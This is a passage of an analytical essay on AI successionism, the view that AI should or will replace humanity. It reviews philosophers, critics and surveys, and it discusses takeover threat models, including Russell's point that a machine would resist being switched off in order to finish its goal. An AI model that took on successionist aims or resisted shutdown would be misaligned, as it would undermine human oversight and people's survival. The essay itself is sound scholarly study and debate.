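Shiller treats our attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. In a podcast interview reported by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция*, 2026), Elon Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page likewise accused him of discriminating by species for wanting to preserve humanity once there were better machine minds. Musk says this disagreement led him to create OpenAI.

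The comparison with racism works best for machines that already exist. A racist denies living people something they are owed. If conscious machines existed, treating their pain as unimportant because they were made of silicon might well be the same kind of wrong. But it is hard to see what we would be denying a machine that nobody has built. Similarly, parents who decline to exchange their child for a happier one are not treating the other child unjustly.

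The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends attachment more generally in *Why Worry about Future Generations?*, arguing that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Someone who loves human music and friendship wants those particular things to continue, and will not be indifferent if something better replaces them. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He suggests that the only question left for us would be which side we were on.

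Attachment to humanity is a limited reply. It justifies keeping humanity going even if we cannot prove that humans are better, but it does not justify cruelty to machines. The reply is also weaker over long periods. People love their grandchildren, but few feel anything for the particular humans who will live in 10,000 years, and those humans might seem as strange to us as a machine would.

### People who are alive now

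Almost everyone who defends replacement says that it must not involve killing. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns sets aside the value of future lives and judges extinction by whether people now alive could reasonably object to it. On this view, humanity could die out without anyone doing wrong if nobody suffered and everybody chose freely.

That permits the kind of ending Shiller has in mind, but it is very hard to arrange. If 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people were persuaded and had no biological children, the remaining 83 million and their descendants could keep humanity going indefinitely. Shiller grants that people may have a right to biological children. If they do, extinction requires nearly everyone to agree, because a determined minority can prevent it. Someone who wanted extinction anyway would have to override that right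 or make it too expensive to use. Moravec's robot companies would make it too expensive for Ana, the warehouse worker, by driving up the price of land and energy.

### Are AIs our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the singularity with Vinge in the 1990s, thinks the quarrel rests on putting AI in the wrong category. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. His *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that future AIs are literally our descendants.

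Hanson takes the word "descendant" from a general theory of evolution in which DNA is one special case. If a thing tends to cause similar things that share this tendency, evolution selects for the tendency, and the later things are descendants of the earlier one. Humans pass on customs and skills as well as genes, so somebody who learns your habits is your descendant in this sense. A novel you write is also your descendant, and technically so is a pebble you kick into another pebble.

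He does not think that all descendants deserve equal support. A row of pebbles soon comes to rest, and the pebbles share almost nothing with the person who kicked the first one. Hanson favours descendants that:

- inherit more of our features;
- most need our help;
- do least harm to our other descendants;
- are likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances.

He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these standards because they are already inheriting as much of our culture as they can.

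Readers replied that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and one compared AIs to alien invaders because their brains and bodies do not work like ours. The serious objection was that Hanson has not explained why anyone should *care* about descendants in his wider sense. He may define the word as he likes, but people do not love their children for satisfying a definition, and a fact about what evolved creatures tend to do is not a reason to do it.

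Hanson's own standards also count against some successors. An AI that took resources our biological children needed would harm our other descendants, so he would have to rank it lower. The division between rivals and descendants can also shift over time. An unbuilt AI cannot be a rival, but once built it would live alongside humans and might compete with them for decades.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die. This gives people a reason to create them in addition to having human children. If humans did die out for some other reason, having left somebody behind would also be a comfort.

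### Sutton's inevitability and Faggella's test

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, bases his case more on what he expects to happen. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

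Inevitability would not make succession good, any more than the certainty of death makes death good. Sutton seems to recognise this, since he says we can choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified, and he recommends pride. His first step is also weaker than it looks. The ban on biological weapons, which Joy took as his model, did not need a single authority for all of humanity, though it proved hard to enforce.

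Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He calls the second autopoiesis, a biological term for a living system's ability to produce and maintain itself. A machine that calculated pi forever would fail at least the second test. Faggella has called for international coordination because he fears that an AI race would produce an unworthy successor.

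His criteria leave out how the successor would treat us. A conscious, endlessly inventive being could meet both and still be cruel. The criteria would also be hard to apply in time. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and developers would need to know whether a machine qualified before giving it power, because an unworthy one might not give that power back.

### Torres's kinds of extinction

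People who argue about replacement often use "human extinction" for different events. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who is now a sharp critic of the movement, distinguishes three kinds. In *terminal* extinction, our species disappears for good, whether or not anything follows it. In *final* extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In *normative* extinction, it leaves successors, but they lack something we think essential, such as consciousness.

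An asteroid that killed everyone would cause final extinction. Shiller's plan, if it worked, would cause terminal extinction but not final or normative extinction. If the artificial creatures felt nothing, it would also cause normative extinction, and there might be nobody left to notice the mistake. A transhumanist who promises to prevent "human extinction" may mean only the final and normative kinds, as Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows.

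In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres objected that the popular name for this view makes it look rarer than it is. AI successionists want to build new beings from scratch that will displace us. Torres says many others in Silicon Valley reject this but still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres counts both groups as "pro-extinctionists" who disagree only about which successor to prefer. The examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

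Torres is right that the label leaves out people who hope to become the successors. Shiller's reasoning would apply to them too, since an uploaded person might also live better on fewer resources. But wanting to create posthumans is different from wanting ordinary humans to disappear. Torres calls the belief that both could live together the "coexistence view" and rejects it, predicting that posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. Even if that prediction is correct, it shows only that people who hold the view are mistaken about what would happen, not that they secretly want extinction. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

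The same difficulty arises with the blogger Scott Alexander. In another post, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres quotes him as warning that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave us in a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres reads Alexander as a pro-extinctionist, while another commentator reads him as preferring human disempowerment in an AI-run utopia. The quoted passage supports neither reading well. It shows that Alexander opposes a permanent ban and wants scientists to have time to make AI safe first. Torres has stronger support in *AI 2040*, the scenario Alexander was defending, in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. Those AIs would be successors even though the humans they governed were alive and well.

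### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how ordinary people judge human extinction, with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They agreed that extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or that between 80% dead and everyone dead.

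Participants judged which difference was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80% of people dying, or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. Parfit, who used 99% instead of 80%, had argued that the second difference is much greater, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. In the basic version of the experiment, only about 23% of participants agreed with him. Most seemed to be thinking about the deaths, and the first difference involves far more of them.

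Participants answered differently in other versions. A little under half found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and most did when they read that a surviving humanity would go on to a utopian future.

The sterilisation result counts against Shiller's hope that a gentle ending will be easier to accept. Removing the deaths made more people notice the loss that extinction itself would bring. The utopia result is more encouraging for him, because it suggests that people care how good the future is, not only whether it contains humans. But the participants were considering a future that humanity would lose, with nobody to replace it. To test the case for a successor directly, researchers would have to ask whether people would accept a utopia with machines in it as compensation.

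### How far the view has spread

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026). One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. According to Samuel, Faggella called him brave and said he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

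There are signs of wider interest inside the industry. Introducing a podcast interview with the reporter Jasmine Sun, Qureshi (2026) says the motives Sun found among people making frontier AI include belief in building a worthy successor, optimism about humanity, and a conviction that the technology cannot be stopped. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that within three weeks of moving to San Francisco, she had found that many people there saw giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who worked at a large AI laboratory, told her he would not prefer this but feared everyone might die. He was resigned to a successor rather than welcoming one. These reports show that some people who build AI hold the view, but neither Teslo nor Sun measured how common it is. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects such ideas to spread because they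 make the risks less painful to think about.

Elon Musk is the best-known possible convert. He has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and hands over to it. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates his first use of the comparison to 3 August 2014, when he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In Quotewise's version, he added that this was "increasingly probable". In early October 2026 he made the role he had feared sound like an achievement, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

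Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. Torres reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to mean that humanity was building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) connected the post with the enormous chip factory that Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. The magazine asked xAI whether AI successionism was company policy, but the company did not immediately respond. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) read the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning by Musk, who still worried about AI safety.

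The sentence fits either reading. It describes success for a bootloader but leaves open whether humans are anything more than one, and what should happen to them afterwards. In a real computer, the bootloader stays on the machine after the main system has started, but it has nothing left to do.

Musk's later remarks are clearer about control than about survival. Later that month, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), he said it seemed impossible for humans to stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us. In December, Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reported him saying he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop. Together, these remarks suggest that Musk expects a successor and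 hopes people will live on under it, which Shiller would consider a waste of the farmland needed to feed them.

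## The case that the story is religious or political myth

Musk's hope of spreading superintelligence to the stars has a precedent in Moravec's "Mind Fire", a wave of thinking machines that would sweep across the universe. Scholars of religion find much older precedents in the Bible. They and some critics of the technology industry think we should explain why people believe such stories before we decide whether to believe them.

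### Geraci's four parallels

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) examines popular science books that promise superhuman machines and immortality through uploading. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls this writing "Apocalyptic AI" and treats Moravec and Kurzweil as its main authors. He compares their books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In those texts the end of the world is good news for the faithful, because God is about to defeat the evil that makes them suffer.

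The ancient authors divide the world into good and evil, and Moravec and Kurzweil also divide it in two, into the mind, which they value, and the body, which they think holds the mind back.

This division leaves both groups alienated from the world they live in. The ancient authors see good people suffering. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that we learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thinks the waste of knowledge is the worst thing about a person's death.

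Both also expect a new world soon. The ancient authors are certain it will come because they believe God has planned it. Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and the steady growth of computing power, which Kurzweil extends into a general law of accelerating progress. Their new world is a cyberspace full of minds. The two-stage ending that Geraci and Robinson see in Moravec also has a model in the older texts, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed.

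Finally, people need new bodies to enter the new world. In the religious story, God gives the faithful glorified, angelic bodies. In the technological one, uploaded people get robot bodies at first and later only virtual ones. The dead also return as simulations, which Moravec and Kurzweil consider as good as the originals because they think a person is a pattern rather than a particular body.

These parallels fit the hope of uploading better than the fear of being displaced. In the displacement argument, the new world arrives, but humans get no new bodies and no place in it. Carlsmith's argument about AI fits even less well, since it does not set mind against body, treats nothing as certain and promises nobody salvation. The resemblance to Revelation is therefore a better reason to be suspicious of uploading than to dismiss the warnings.

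Geraci argues that Jewish and Christian belief produced the modern story, and he uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Geraci links these beliefs to the way Japanese people welcome robots in public life. The comparison suggests that religion affects how people feel about robots, but it provides little evidence about what robots will do, including whether they will take people's jobs.

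### Hughes on technological millennialism

James Hughes, the transhumanist who wants citizenship for all persons, accepts much of the comparison to religion. He traces technological millennialism, the belief that technology will soon bring a golden age, to Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin. They expected reason and science to conquer disease and eventually death.

He also finds the same hopes outside Judaism and Christianity. In one Buddhist text, a future Buddha establishes a kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years. This weakens Geraci's explanation, because people who had never read Revelation also linked a perfect society with very long life. Perhaps both hopes come from a nearly universal dislike of death. More specific parallels, such as the two-stage ending, are harder to explain that way.

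Hughes fits the fear into the religious pattern. Many American Protestants expect God to lift believers out of the world and leave everyone else behind to suffer. According to Hughes, most people who look forward to the singularity similarly expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. Moravec warns that humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten for their materials.

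Believers in the singularity usually reject the comparison to religion. They say that humans would cause the event, that its outcome is uncertain, that nobody would punish unbelievers, and that their expectations rest on evidence. The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomes the comparison and thinks technology may help fulfil prophecies of resurrection.

Hughes objects most to the idea that technology advances regardless of what people do, because it makes politics seem pointless. He also accused Yudkowsky's institute of magical thinking for hoping to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from dangerous ones. That criticism fits Yudkowsky's later position less well. By 2023 Yudkowsky was warning that everyone would die if people built superintelligence, which is a reason for political action to stop them.

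### AI prophets

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that leading figures in AI talk like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, mostly without realising it. The term "prophetic memory" refers to a set of patterns, inherited from the Bible, for how someone who knows the future should speak. The researchers looked for these patterns in books, interviews, news reports and social media posts.

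They compare the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" with Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under heavens without light. They also cite Sam Altman, who tells an interviewer what "we'll see in the coming years". Two Hebrew titles for a prophet also come from verbs meaning "to see".

Lagerkvist and colleagues admit that Altman's phrase may sound commonplace, but argue that the speaker matters because people expect Altman to know what is coming. People expect that of a finance minister too. Harari denies being a prophet, but Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that Amos did too. If both predicting the future and refusing the title make someone resemble a prophet, it is hard to see what an expert could say that would count against the theory. They also searched for material that combined AI with the apocalypse, so their examples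 cannot show how common such language is.

Lagerkvist and colleagues are more convincing about how the mood has changed. Kurzweil was optimistic in 2005, but they regard wholly optimistic speakers as exceptions today. Many now combine promises with warnings. In February 2022 Altman wrote that we could cure all human diseases, and in May 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lagerkvist and colleagues think this mixture gives such speakers authority, because people frightened of a technology look to those who understand it for guidance.

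The Hebrew Bible's test for false prophets is whether their predictions come true. Lagerkvist and colleagues say we will have to wait for the result. But if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to apply the test, so people have to judge it beforehand by the arguments and any early evidence.

### What Singler saw and heard

According to Geraci and Robinson, the anthropologist Beth Singler thinks that both the hopes and the fears about AI stem from anxiety. In work published in 2019, she compared a transhumanist conference with LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking.

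A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the two-day conference at an old British university. Between 50 and 60 people came on the second day, about four men for every woman. A speaker whom Singler calls E said that we have a strong duty to end the suffering of all sentient beings, and that technology could make people happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World* as a warning. E replied that low moods go with defeat and subordination, so happier citizens would be more active. The discussion moved on to posthumans who would leave Earth behind. Singler suggested to some attendees that the society's search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk about God. They strongly denied this.

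Singler, who mostly read LessWrong without posting, describes a thought experiment that a member called Roko posted there in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence so committed to human welfare that it would punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. It might torment simulated copies of the dead. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Some members said the thought experiment reminded them of what they had heard in Sunday school.

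The same event could produce either mood. During the conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One speaker was pleased because he had won a bet about when this would happen, while someone who watched the match wrote online that they were now scared.

Singler's approach, which she calls an anthropology of anxiety, is to record when people are afraid, describe the forms their fear takes, and look for its sources in their culture. She suggests that AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. She thinks hope reflects anxiety too, because people who long for a world without suffering are distressed by the present one.

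Singler chose the two groups to illustrate hope and despair, so they cannot show how common either is. Roko's idea is also a poor example of the worry about misaligned AI, since his machine is dangerous because it cares so much about human welfare. "Mind out of place" may explain why a robot that leaps over obstacles is unsettling, but it does not explain Moravec's economic argument, since Ana's rival need not seem to have a mind at all. People can also be anxious about real dangers. A patient's terror while waiting for test results does not indicate what the results will be.

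### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the critic of successionism, give the story a political origin. They trace talk of existential risk to a group of ideologies that they call TESCREAL. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list its seven parts:

- **Transhumanism**;
- **Extropianism**, a strongly libertarian form of transhumanism that Max More led in California;
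- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that superhuman machines will soon transform the world;
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space;
- **Rationalism**, here the movement around LessWrong;
- **Effective Altruism**, which tries to use money and time where they will do the most good;
- **Longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

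These movements share members and ideas. Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who inspired many longtermists. A small group with similar hopes could easily mistake its own preoccupations for humanity's greatest problem.

But these movements also contain serious disagreements. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, Hughes found twice as many members on the left as conservatives and libertarians combined. Only a minority of transhumanists expected the singularity by 2050. Some wanted government to regulate new technologies and make them available to everyone, while the Extropians blamed regulation for slow progress. We therefore cannot infer from someone's place in the bundle whether they want to build superintelligence quickly, slowly or never.

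Tracing the story to these movements also does not show how much of it is true. Torres, after all, predicts that posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, which is a version of the same fear.

### Ali and "White Crisis"

Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University, thinks Geraci overlooked race. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) uses "White Crisis" to mean white people's anxiety when others challenge their dominance. He suggests that talk of existential risk from AI is a way, perhaps only a rhetorical one, of preserving that dominance.

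Ali's argument depends on who has counted as human. He says that during European colonisation, Europeans treated themselves as human and the people they colonised as less than human. Now that others contest this division, he sees a new one forming between humans and the transhumans above them. The people who expect to become transhuman are mostly white, male and Western, so the new division preserves the old ranking. Ali calls this "algorithmic racism" because each version repeats the same operation of ranking one group above another.

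He also thinks Geraci misses part of the history of Western apocalyptic belief by leaving out Islam. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, whose division of history into three ages influenced later ideas of progress, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Columbus shared Joachim's apocalyptic views and saw himself as helping to free Jerusalem.

Ali is right that one group dominated some of these communities. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 2,021 respondents said they had been assigned male at birth and 393 female, and 2,059 of 3,181 were white and non-Hispanic. In the displacement story, everyone also faces what Europeans did to other peoples, which is history for those whose ancestors lived through conquest. Annas and colleagues predicted that posthumans would see ordinary humans as savages.

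A group's membership is weak evidence of its motives, however, and Ali's theory is hard to test. He cites the geographer Alastair Bonnett's finding that fear of white decline was strongest when white supremacism was most open, so both confidence and anxiety can count as signs of a White Crisis. Ali claims only that the crisis contributes to transhumanism and makes it more urgent. That is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

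### Existential risk in journals and politics

Bareis and colleagues reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 papers. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, 81 remained.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed compared humans and machines as rivals, and that a considerable number linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. Many gave probabilities or dates, which the reviewers think makes guesses look like measurements. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that any future AI would depend on. The reviewers conclude that most of these scenarios are "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

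Some of this criticism is fair, since papers that assume machines will become conscious should argue for that assumption. But Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments do not depend on machines being conscious, and Carlsmith did not present his probabilities as measurements. The review left out books, reports and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place, and its search predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, which is largely about companies, governments and money.

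Bareis and colleagues also argue that the story has shifted political attention and power. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies legally liable. Because attention is limited, Bareis and colleagues fear that politicians who worry about runaway machines will neglect existing problems, such as the power of the largest technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable people.

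The evidence for this is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which shows that the warning did not always prevail. The bill would also have placed new duties on the companies whose power worries the reviewers, so both concerns can be reasons to support the same law. Bareis and colleagues also claim that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is a strange choice, because Lagerkvist and colleagues cite him as a rare complete optimist who says AI will save the world and that we have a moral duty to build it.

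### What the origin of a belief can show

A belief can have a religious or political origin and still be true. During the Cold War, the threat of nuclear weapons encouraged people who already expected the end of the world, but the weapons were real. Geraci recognises this and says the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter because they shape public debate, "whether or not they are plausible".

The story's origins matter more to someone who believes it because other people do. If 20 experts each came to fear superintelligence independently, their agreement would be more impressive than if all 20 took the view from the same book, which would leave only one argument to assess. The critics of the TESCREAL bundle therefore give us a good reason not to be impressed by the number of believers, but no reason to reject Carlsmith's premises, which anyone can examine without sharing his background.

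The political explanation also has to account for people who fear successors but oppose transhumanism. These include Fukuyama, Annas and colleagues, and some conservative Christians. Tom Horn, a retired minister, claims that Satan will use transhumanist technologies to create nephilim, demonic hybrids of angels and humans. His fear is openly religious, but he is an opponent of the movement.

Transhumanists are mostly secular. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, about two-thirds of members described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human achievement rather than from God. This is consistent with Geraci's claim that secular authors have borrowed a religious pattern.

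Apocalyptic expectations are also much more common than transhumanism. In a 2012 Ipsos survey of 21 countries, 14% of respondents, and 22% of those in the United States, said they believed the world would end in their lifetimes. The question was about the end of the world in general, so it does not measure how many people feared machines or posthumans. But the result suggests that a warning about human extinction would find a large audience well outside Silicon Valley.

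### Ćirković's objection

Critics also disagree about which movements belong together. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the poet and critic Adam Kirsch pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without us. He argues that both groups look forward to a world without humans and might even join forces.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade sympathetic to transhumanism, calls this a false symmetry in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of Kirsch's book and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. He says most transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable. He adds that extinction would end all further choices, whereas a future with posthumans could still contain ordinary people or their values.

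Ćirković blames the confusion on the mistaken belief that new forms of life must wipe out the old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds and lizards flourished alongside mammals. He thinks some transhumanists make the same mistake when they assume that AI, as the next step in evolution, must exterminate us. He calls that idea "unsupported nonsense", although he defends research on existential risks in general. This combination of views is further evidence that people in the TESCREAL bundle do not all tell the same story.

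Ćirković shows that replacement is not inevitable, but his examples all survived, while most of Moravec's southern marsupials died out. Survivors can also lose a great deal of power. Birds are living dinosaurs, and there are billions of them, but humans raise many of them in sheds for food.

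## Does greater intelligence bring dominance?

Humans can keep billions of birds in sheds partly because they are more intelligent than birds, but they also need fences, feed, electricity and property law. In the displacement argument, intelligence is the main source of such control. According to its Dominance step, beings who surpass us and have aims of their own will come to control the world. Defenders of this step often cite cases in which one group has displaced another.

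### Apes, Neanderthals and conquerors

The most familiar case is our relation to the other great apes. There are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what humans do to their forests. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so intelligence seems a natural explanation for the difference.

The timing of humans' rise to dominance suggests that things other than intelligence also mattered. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were scattered hunter-gatherers. They began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Their brains had not grown in the meantime, but they had accumulated a great deal of knowledge, and farming allowed their numbers to grow.

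In 2007 the psychologists Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities, and cause and effect. The children were far better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. Because the children were toddlers, the study does not measure the full difference in intelligence between humans and other apes, but it suggests that much of the human advantage begins with learning from one another.

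Machines could share knowledge much more easily than people do, because engineers can copy a trained program, while a child takes years to learn what its parents know. The ape case therefore supports the fear of many machines that pool what they learn more than it supports the fear of one brilliant machine.

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Modern humans may have had better tools or wider trade, but Neanderthals were also few and lived in small, inbred groups. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman reproduced the replacement in a computer model without giving modern humans any advantage in ability. In the model, small bands die out at random and other bands take over their land. New bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa, but once the last Neanderthal band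 dies out, none can replace it. Modern humans may still have been more intelligent, but we cannot infer that from their survival alone.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas involved no difference in intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had steel, horses and guns, but he also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted to end Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population during the war. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, just after a civil war had divided the empire.

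The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that these conquests should worry us because the conquerors' advantages were so modest. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease. But the Portuguese mostly held ports and did not conquer the large states inland. Europeans also controlled little of the African interior until the late nineteenth century, partly because malaria killed so many of them.

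None of these cases isolates the effect of intelligence. Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees, but needed numbers and accumulated knowledge to make full use of their intelligence. Modern humans and Spaniards displaced people who may have been just as intelligent. So superior intelligence may be neither sufficient nor necessary for dominance. AI systems can multiply quickly, and they can easily find human allies, since companies and governments profit from using them. For now, they also depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, which would give them reason to be careful about acting against humans.

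### Would a machine want to be in charge?

Many critics of the fear think we are projecting human ambitions, such as the conquerors' desire for land and gold, onto machines. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this objection in *Scientific American* in 2019. They argued that humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals whose rank affected their chances of having children, and that machines have no such history. LeCun also points to orangutans, which are very intelligent but mostly solitary, and show little interest in ruling other orangutans.

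The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine would not need a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid being switched off. If you ask it to fetch coffee, it cannot do so once it is off. This is instrumental convergence again, the claim that control is useful for almost any goal. LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He and Russell disagree mainly about how easily people could avoid building a badly designed machine, and less about what such a machine would do.

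The objection from evolution is also weaker for language models than for machines in general, because developers train them on human writing, much of it about rivalry and power. A model could learn to imitate ambition from that writing without having evolved it.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock doubts that machines would gain much by displacing us. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he argues that AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet, so it has no reason to compete for Earth. He adds that humans work hard to give AI power stations, chips and rare minerals, and that a superintelligence would hardly want to lose servants who need so little in return.

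As with Butler's machines, this reason to treat humans kindly lasts only while machines need us. Stock himself imagines people building robots that can do everything humans do, which would make our service much less valuable. The appeal of space does not help much with the early stages either, because machines would need Earth's factories before they could leave. Stock thinks a superintelligence could easily exterminate us if it wanted to, so his reassurance depends entirely on it not wanting to.

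### How quickly could the gap grow?

People would have a much better chance of noticing and correcting a dangerous goal if machines overtook them slowly. Good's intelligence explosion would leave little time for this. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against such an explosion. He accepts that machines may help to improve machines, but finds no good reason to expect the process to keep accelerating until they far surpass us.

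One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips have improved at a steady exponential rate for decades, but economists estimate that doubling their density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The same could happen to self-improving machines. Each generation would be a better researcher but would face harder problems.

Suppose a laboratory does 100 units of research a year and needs 100 units to double its AI's ability. The first doubling takes a year. Each doubling of ability also doubles the laboratory's output, so after the first one the laboratory does 200 units a year.

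- If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the next needs 300 units and takes a year and a half. The one after that takes two and a quarter years. Progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better.
- If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much research, the next takes nine months, and the one after that less than seven. On paper, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

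An explosion therefore depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a project consists of eight weeks of programming and two weeks of waiting for an experiment to run, a machine that programs instantly still needs two weeks, so faster programming can make the project at most five times faster. A laboratory could shorten the wait by buying more computers, but chips and power stations take time to build.

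His remaining point is that ability does not grow in proportion to computing power. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponential growth in computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but it is less reassuring about dominance, because steady gains can still add up to a one-sided contest. Under the usual rating system, a player 400 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about ten points in every eleven games.

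Researchers now have data on AI that helps to build AI. In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a weaker loop, each gain is smaller than the last. If each gain leads to another one-fifth its size, an initial improvement of 100 points never leads to a total of more than 125. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

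### Three things nobody had seen by 2025

Mohamed El Louadi, who had already co-written a critical paper on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, made a stronger claim at the end of 2025. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that three phenomena were necessary for the predicted catastrophe and that nobody had observed any of them:

- sustained self-improvement;
- autonomous strategic awareness;
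- lethal misalignment that people cannot correct.

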